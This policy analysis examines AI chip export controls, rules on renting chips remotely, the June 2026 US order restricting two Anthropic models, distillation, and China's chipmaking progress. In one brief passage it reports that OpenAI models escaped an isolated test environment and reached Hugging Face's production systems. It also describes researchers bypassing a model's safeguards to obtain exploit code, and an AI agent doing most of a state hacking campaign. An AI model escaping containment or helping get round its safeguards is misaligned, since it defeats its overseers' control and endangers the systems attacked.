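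Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that pool their resources over a network count as one. Tencent's Japanese contract was about 50 times the threshold, and INF Tech's Indonesian cluster more than seven times.

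Smaller rentals remain legal, and 760 H100s running continuously at a realistic speed could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's in four to five months. But they are far too few to develop a leading model in 2026, which also requires many experiments, or to serve millions of users.

Larger customers may still get access to the chips. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so it could approve big rentals whenever an administration wanted to. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an online service shows its users. The same chips can train a language model, and Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run. A supplier that wanted to comply with the limit would have to find out who really owns its customers and what they use the chips for.

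The rule also doesn't cover data centers in the United States. Selling a chip to an American company for use at home isn't an export, so the Bureau has little power over how the chip is used afterward. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred to rent elsewhere because the US government can monitor them more easily on American soil. If they lose access to data centers in Southeast Asia, they may rent in the United States despite the monitoring. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would close this gap by treating remote use as an export, and the defense bill before Congress in December contains licensing rules for remote access.

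The part on five countries deals mainly with smuggling. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if there is no sign of a Chinese customer. This lets the Bureau examine a buyer before the chips leave. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments, although the limits on serving Chinese customers still apply to them.

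Smugglers can move to a country outside the five on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the Bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion, but someone has to notice that the trade has moved. Tan cites government audits that found the Bureau already overstretched by its work on hardware. More license applications will not help it detect these moves unless it also gets more staff.

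The new rule's section on foreign fabs makes it harder to repeat what happened with Huawei's dies. A fab such as TSMC already has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. If Washington has not approved the chip's designer, the fab or the packaging company has to show that the chip is something else. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer or its parent company comes from a country to which AI chip exports require a license. A designer can still hide who owns it. The rule also doesn't affect dies Huawei already has or chips made in China.

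The effect of chip controls depends on how well they are enforced. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips from big American cloud companies, and the United States has 7 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. In another, Washington enforces the rule strictly, stops smuggling and ends H200 sales, and the ratio is 12. On those figures, Chinese companies would have about two-fifths less computing power in 2027 under the stricter scenario.

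China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earths. It makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Tan also warns that the burden of checking customers could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips. That risk looks small for now, because China has few chips to export. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

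Under the strict scenario, the American advantage in 2030 could be 17 times if China's own chip production grows slowly, or 5 times if it grows quickly. That range is wider than the difference strict enforcement makes in 2027, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that chip controls are enough for a long contest. The controls keep foreign chips away from China, but after a few years the outcome depends more on how many chips China can make.

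### Why the same ability needs fewer chips each year

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets developers train an equally good model with fewer operations. Suppose a model takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of its top speed manages about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, so 1,000 of them manage 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. (With 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, it would take about twelve.)

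If the number of operations needed for that ability falls threefold a year, after three years it will have fallen 27-fold, to about 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and 37 chips could perform them in the same 29 days. The number of chips needed is very sensitive to the yearly rate of decline.

| Years later | Chips needed if requirements fall 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
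| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 667 | 333 | 250 |
| 2 | 444 | 111 | 63 |
| 3 | 296 | 37 | 16 |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95 percent range was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year.

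*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that states with few chips benefit much less from better algorithms. Earlier work had implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period one at a time on small models, and used other studies to estimate the effects of the rest. Together, these innovations explained a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

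If future innovations also work best at large scale, the 1.5-fold column is a better guide than the other two for a state with few chips. But the "small" models in those experiments were far smaller than any model that would take 1,000 chips a month to train. A state with several hundred H100s falls somewhere in between, and nobody has directly measured the rate at that scale. Such a state can also use the transformer from the start, because the design is public.

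The estimates also measure progress in predicting text, and the rate for writing software or finding security flaws may be higher or lower. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so an outside state may get the improvements late or not at all. Some of the gains come from training on the outputs of better models, which someone must build first. And a model that took little compute to train can still need many chips to run, especially if it reasons at length before it answers.

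Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that a better algorithm lets more people reach an existing capability, but also lets whoever has the most chips reach a new one first. So algorithmic progress doesn't by itself erase a lead.

Rapid growth in computing power and better algorithms helps explain why a large lead in chips is worth so little time. Suppose America's computing power triples every year, and better algorithms also make each operation three times as useful. Together they multiply what American companies can do by nine each year. A rival with the same algorithms would be about 11 months behind the United States if it had a seventh of the chips, and about 14 months behind if it had a twelfth. On these assumptions, moving from Rhodium Group's lenient scenario to its strict one would add about three months to the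 American lead.

The actual lead of six to nine months is a little shorter than the calculation implies, perhaps because of distillation and open-weight models. The lead would be longer if American companies kept their best methods secret, or if progress slowed, since the same gap in chips would then take longer to make up. Three months could matter a great deal if AI were about to do most AI research, which is why people who expect that soon care so much about enforcement.

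A fixed limit on ability is much harder to maintain. In the example, the number of chips needed falls from 1,000 to 16 in less than four years at the threefold rate and in about ten at the 1.5-fold rate. Sixteen chips are few enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. A coalition could lower its limits as methods improved, but it would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters, including many that people had bought for ordinary work.

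## Can AI models be kept inside participating states?

Governments can slow the spread of AI models, but they have no good way to stop it. A developer can guard its weights and choose its customers, and in June 2026 the US government briefly ordered one developer to deny access to all foreigners. But Chinese companies publish open models that are only about three months behind the best that American companies sell, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. Withholding closed models therefore gains a few months, and perhaps more for skills such as hacking, where open models are further behind.

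### How few chips it takes to run a model

A state with few chips can run a model it could never have trained. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them can hold the model (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). Running the model also takes memory for the text it reads and writes, which is one reason Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

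Training takes far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Eighteen H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, would need more than 25 years to train it. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, an American model from 2025, is much higher, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but more speculative.

| Task | H100s needed |
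|---|---|
| Hold Kimi K3's weights in memory | 18 |
| Train Kimi K2.5 in 90 days | About 1,900 |
| Train Grok 4 in 90 days | About 160,000 |

Chip controls that would stop a state from training a leading model may therefore do little to stop it from running one. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China by the end of 2025 could run about 10,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each. Rules that measure chips only by speed can also miss a cluster big enough to run a model. MIRI's draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15 percent of the H100's speed, so 15 H20s could hold Kimi K3 but would count as little more than 2 H100-equivalents.

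Running a model for many users takes far more computing capacity than running it for a few. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A spy agency that wants help breaking into a few networks needs dozens of chips, while a country that wants AI to do much of its office work or research needs whole data centers. Chip controls can limit large-scale use, but a coalition that worries about small-scale hacking has to withhold the model too.

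### Stealing the weights

An outside state that stole a closed model's weights would have the whole model and could strip out its safeguards. To prevent that, a developer has to stop both foreign hackers and its own employees from copying them.

Large models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. If the machines holding a model as big as Kimi K3 could send out only 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights would take 16 days, and someone might notice. The same limit would still allow several thousand replies to customers at a time, because replies are mostly short text. Developers can also encrypt the weights and let very few people handle an unencrypted copy.

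These defenses have to work everywhere the model runs. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If participating states hosted one another's models, a model's weights would be only as safe as the worst-guarded data center that held them.

Attackers can now use AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, detected in September 2025, in which an AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign attacked about 30 organizations, including technology companies, and got into a few. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company had thought was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both cases make it harder to trust that a developer's network will keep intruders out, though neither is a known theft of a leading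 model's weights.

Good security can probably stop most criminals, but a government willing to keep trying for years needs to succeed only once. A stolen model soon goes out of date, however. If open models catch up with it within months, the government's advantage lasts only that long, unless it has used the time to do something irreversible.

Export law adds little protection here. Sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a foreign customer's question, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the largest closed models. But a license requirement doesn't stop people who are willing to break the law. A government can do more by setting security standards and checking that developers meet them.

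### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Paid access is much easier to cut off than access through stolen weights, because the developer can turn customers away. The US government first used this power in June 2026.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received a Commerce Department order, in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a license before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

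Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

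Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that this was routine defensive work. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, China already had everything Amazon's method had got out of Fable. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting it. The government may have feared that someone would find a more serious bypass next. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos is better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled human experts.

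Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)).

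It is hard to tell how typical the case was. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). The Bureau had not sent the order to other departments for the review that license applications get, and Kessler said it didn't have to. An executive order of June 2 had already invited developers to show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of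 the models" if they didn't take up the invitation. That threat may matter more than the 18-day ban, since it puts strong pressure on developers to take part in a voluntary system.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a license for every foreign person in the world (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The department had also never claimed that giving someone access to a model was an export.

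The Bureau's earlier advice on remote computing suggested otherwise. Mayer Brown also takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked power over remote use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument in more detail. A deemed export requires a "release," which normally means revealing the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or source code. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

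Commerce's best reply is that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can reproduce part of the model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where an engineer can work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that existing law already covers access to models, but it doesn't show that Congress would be wrong to change the law, especially if distillation has become a common way to build competing models.

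The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That might cover detailed help with a restricted chipmaking process, but not help with an essay. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, whatever they were asked, so it didn't use this theory.

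An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the order a week later without settling the legal question, and the Bureau's November rule on rented chips did not resolve it either. Participating states that want to control access to models would have a stronger legal basis if they passed laws explicitly authorizing those controls.

### Sorting users by nationality

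The June order was supposed to exclude foreigners, but in practice it excluded everyone. An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but no record of their citizenship. Employees from dozens of countries may also share one company account. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of its users, who by its own estimate numbered in the hundreds of millions.

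The June 26 letter solved the problem by approving organizations instead of individuals. It exempted a list of entities "and their foreign national employees" (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Governments in a members-only agreement could likewise approve organizations, which would then take responsibility for their staff. That is practical for a model with a few hundred or a few thousand institutional customers. For a consumer product, developers could block whole countries and require identification for the most sensitive uses, which would keep out most ordinary users in non-participating states.

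A foreign government could still open accounts through a front company in a participating state. Chip smugglers also use front companies, but they have to get the chips through customs. The developer might notice suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason. But someone who needs only a few answers has a good chance of going unnoticed. Reddie adds that relying on developers to watch their users makes the developers gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

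### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is easier to spot because it needs many more answers to train the new model on. If the answers include their reasoning, the new model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. This saves much of the cost of finding out which training methods and examples work.

To stop other developers from training on its model's answers, an American developer has to recognize customers who are collecting training data, even if they spread their requests over many accounts. It can also hide more of the model's reasoning. Both measures affect honest customers, some of whom send millions of requests or need to see why a model reached its answer. Nobody can stop developers from training on answers that other people have already posted online.

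Developers did more than the government to stop distillation in 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. The executive branch also had not issued a comprehensive policy against the practice. Anthropic reported industrial-scale distillation attempts and introduced new defenses. One kept customers from changing earlier turns in a conversation, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

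These defenses seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on rented chips could push the launch into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had also had delays.

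That is weak evidence for such a large claim, because it depends on anonymous sources and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame American obstruction. Z.AI also released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week. It has only 750 billion parameters, but the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, Z.AI has other ways to make progress.

There is better evidence that distillation is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organizations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The practice is legal, and common in other countries too. The number of documents doesn't show how much worse Chinese models would be without distillation.

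Training compute gives a rough upper limit. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computing power to train. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, six months of progress explains a factor of about 1.7, which leaves a factor of between 6 and 7 for everything else.

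Distillation could account for much of the remainder, but Moonshot may also have trained its model more efficiently or prepared it better for the tests. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Distillation may save Chinese developers a great deal of computing power, but these numbers aren't enough to separate its effect from that of ordinary good engineering.

Distillation also has a limit that helps the leader, because a developer can copy only what appears in a stronger model's answers. The news site The Decoder suggested that this limit might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at hacking. American safeguards block many requests for hacking help, so there are fewer good answers to learn from. If that explanation is right, filters against misuse also keep some dangerous skills out of distilled models. But a developer with enough chips can train those skills directly.

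### Research and the people who do it

An outside state can also use published papers and the knowledge of people who have built models to learn how to build its own. To prevent this, participating states would have to review research before publication and stop experts from working on the same problems elsewhere, which is the purpose of the MIRI draft's ban on assisting research.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers how states could check compliance with such rules. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The other half needed more, and researchers often have to test an idea at a larger scale to find out whether it still works. An outside state short of chips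 would therefore have more trouble testing its ideas at scale than coming up with them.

The researchers may be easier to find. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people matter to work at the frontier. The paper lists 28 measures, including international search warrants and AI systems that search a developer's code for banned work, as well as the interviews, auditors and help for whistleblowers already in MIRI's plans. Several have precedents. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Others look much weaker. Scher includes lie detectors but admits that scientists have not established their reliability.

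Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but acknowledges that the estimate is speculative. Most scientists and investors would probably obey such a law. The estimate also depends on how many countries join. If China stayed outside, its researchers could continue the work and publish their results, and dissatisfied researchers elsewhere could move there.

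A ban on taking jobs in outside states would be hard to enforce, because researchers can take useful ideas abroad without carrying any documents. It might also discourage foreign researchers from coming to participating states. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models until the government exempted them two weeks later. A country that depends on immigrant researchers can't easily treat them as a security risk without damaging its own lead.

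These controls may matter less if AI systems take over most AI research. A coalition would then have fewer people to watch, but an outside state with a good enough model could run as many artificial researchers as its chips allowed. Scher therefore includes withholding such models among the measures needed to limit research. The model would then be the most valuable knowledge to protect, so it would matter more whether weights are secure and whether they are published.

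### How good the published models are

A government can forbid its own developers to publish model weights, but it can't recall weights that others have already published. The effect of a ban on users in outside states therefore depends on how much they lose by relying on published models.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their first test, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured how far the model could go toward exploiting 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most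 serious outcome. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times.

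These results show that a model anyone can download can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without human help, once it has a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The scores may also overstate the American models' advantage for an ordinary attacker, who could use those models only with their safeguards on.

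Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on what they measure.

| Estimate by | What it compares | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open models, 2026 average | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

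*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for how far open models trail closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). When its weights were released on November 4, it matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US ban on publishing weights would therefore not have affected the best open model.

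The gap in hacking ability has been shrinking too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and the institute's newer estimate is 4 to 7 months. The institute warned that the newer figure doesn't show whether open models will soon match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 failed to take over any of its 41 targets, which suggests that open models will take longer to match those jumps than to catch up on general tests. CAISI (2026) also found a much longer gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro than Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though CAISI tested an earlier model and used different tests.

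All of these estimates compare models that customers can use. A developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, in which case the real lead is longer. That matters if the developer is using the private model to speed up its own research.

### What withholding closed models achieves

When an outside state publishes strong models, controls on closed models mainly delay attackers' access to similar capabilities. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. But defenders need access to the closed model to do this, and the June order took that access away from those in allied countries. A better-designed control would give them access first, as Anthropic's trusted-partner program was meant to do.

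Controls on access could also lengthen the gap, because distillation is one reason it is short. If the defenses that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened in 2026 keep working, the next Chinese models should come out later or be further behind at release. The delay to GLM-5.5 fits that prediction, but one late model isn't enough to confirm it.

Chip controls may work against this effort by making it more attractive for developers to publish their models' weights. Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. As Krywko points out, publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve itself. A Chinese developer with plenty of chips might prefer to keep its weights private and charge for access, as most leading American developers do.

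The value of model controls depends heavily on whether China takes part. A supplier group that excludes China can deny it the newest American models for a while, but can't stop Chinese developers from publishing their own models for others to download. An agreement that includes China could cut off the main source of strong open models. But it could limit only future models, because anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using and improving it.

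## How close is China to making advanced AI chips on its own?

China already makes AI chips, but on foreign machines. SMIC prints Huawei's processors with immersion DUV machines from ASML, and the first Chinese replacements were still in testing in late 2026. China's EUV machine is a prototype that has not made a chip. If every foreign supplier cut China off, SMIC could keep making AI chips while its existing machines lasted, but any expansion would depend on Chinese machines that no fab is yet known to use in volume production.

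News reports often conflate four milestones that can be years apart. The first is a prototype, which shows that a machine can work. The second is first shipments, when a few machines go to customers' fabs for engineers to test and adjust. The third is volume production, when a fab uses the machines every day to make chips for sale. The fourth is competitive cost, when customers who could buy from anyone choose those chips. China has reached different milestones in different parts of the supply chain.

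| Part of the supply chain | China's position in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Volume production | Less serious than elsewhere |
| Logic chips | Volume production on imported machines | Few working dies per wafer |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shipments reported | Years behind South Korea |
| Immersion DUV machines | First shipments, still in testing | Lenses, light sources, reliability |
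| EUV machines | Prototype | Mirrors, power and most of what follows |

### What SMIC can make without EUV

Some of the best evidence about SMIC comes from the Kirin 9030, the main processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, which SMIC made with a new process, N+3. The research firm TechInsights analyzed the chip in December 2025. It called the chip China's most advanced so far and found "incremental but meaningful scaling" beyond SMIC's previous process, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

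SMIC made 7-nanometer chips without EUV machines, but it still needed ASML's equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes these chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the fab's skill but can't go below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and their best lenses have an aperture of 1.35, so with k at 0.28 they print lines about 40 nanometers wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so with an aperture of 0.33 and the same k, the lines could be about 11 nanometers wide. Despite the name, the finest lines in a 7-nanometer process are about 15 to 20 nanometers wide, which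 EUV can print in one exposure but immersion DUV can't.

A fab without EUV gets around this limit by patterning the same layer repeatedly. It prints temporary lines 80 nanometers apart, measured from center to center, and coats them with a thin film. It then etches away the film except on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. This leaves two thin walls of film for each line, spaced 40 nanometers apart, which the fab uses as a stencil. Repeating the process, which engineers call quadruple patterning, leaves four walls for each original line. Huawei has filed patents on a version of this, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

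This produces long parallel lines. The fab then needs more exposures to cut them into circuits, and each cut has to land within a few nanometers of its target. Every additional step takes machine time and adds another chance that a speck of dust or a slight misalignment will ruin the chip.

Defects lower the yield of large chips the most. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with no defects is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. A phone processor might cover 1.2 square centimeters, and an AI die 6.

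| Defects per square centimeter | Phone processors without a defect | AI dies without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |

A fab can therefore make good phone chips with a process that would ruin nearly all its AI dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 won't be viable for data center AI chips, because DUV's limits and the newness of the process will keep yields low on such large dies. The formula somewhat underestimates how many dies are usable, since designers can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. SMIC should also get better at N+3 with practice.

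Practice may not be enough, though. Intel ran into a similar problem between 2015 and 2023, when it worked without EUV while TSMC used it, according to Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*. Intel had this problem even though it had decades of experience and could buy the best of every other tool.

While lithography machines are scarce, a poor yield limits how many AI chips China can make, as well as the profit on them. The Chinese government can cover the losses if it wants the chips badly enough, but machine time is harder to replace. If a wafer has room for 60 AI dies, a fab gets 36 good ones at a 60 percent yield and 9 at a 15 percent yield, so at the lower yield it needs four times as many exposures to make the same number of chips.

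CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), which summarizes a paper by the research publication The Substrate, puts China's logic chips three to five years behind TSMC's. It finds that the best Chinese AI chips have specifications closer to what Nvidia sold about five years ago than to what it sells now.

Huawei says it can narrow the gap without EUV. In May 2026 its head of chips, He Tingbo, announced LogicFolding, a design method that is supposed to fit more transistors on a chip and move data between them faster, and promised 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031, three years after TSMC expects to start mass-producing its own. This would be a remarkable achievement because, as Fortune points out, the industry generally believes that nobody can mass-produce chips at 5 nanometers or better without EUV. But Huawei could use the 1.4-nanometer label for a chip that performs like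 TSMC's on some tasks while having much larger transistors, and a better layout wouldn't by itself raise SMIC's yield.

### How many AI chips Huawei gets

Huawei's past sales are a limited measure of SMIC's ability, because TSMC may have made more than 2 million of the roughly 2.4 million dies in the chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. That would leave only about 400,000 for SMIC. Huawei's output should become a much better measure as TSMC's dies run out.

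The *Financial Times* reported in 2025, according to TrendForce, that China intended to triple its output of AI processors in 2026, with three new fabs for Huawei's chips starting up by the end of that year. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's count. Tripling that would mean about 400,000 a quarter, or 13 percent of what Nvidia shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025.

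The investment research firm Bernstein expects much faster growth, according to a post by gotodistance in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. It forecasts that Chinese companies' supply of AI chips will grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, then more than double in each of the next two years to reach $91 billion in 2028. That would exceed Chinese demand, forecast at $88 billion, so China would be self-sufficient.

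A forum post is a poor source for such precise numbers. Even if the post is accurate, supply would have to grow almost fivefold in the two years after 2026, and the new fabs would need machines and memory that are hard for China to get. The figures also measure money rather than computing power. Huawei can charge more for the same computing power when its customers can't buy Nvidia's best chips, so China could meet all its demand with domestic chips and still have far less computing power than the United States.

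### The immersion DUV machines from Shanghai

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was set up in August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and has no website. It had absorbed teams from the start-up Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, an older Chinese lithography company. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as its first customers.

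Other reports give different numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported all five machines delivered by the end of July. All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year* also mentions Chinese reports of six. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in September a target of 12 by the end of 2026, but named Yuliangsheng as the maker. The two companies share an address in Shanghai, so the figures probably refer to the same effort. Some of the 12 may be prototypes.

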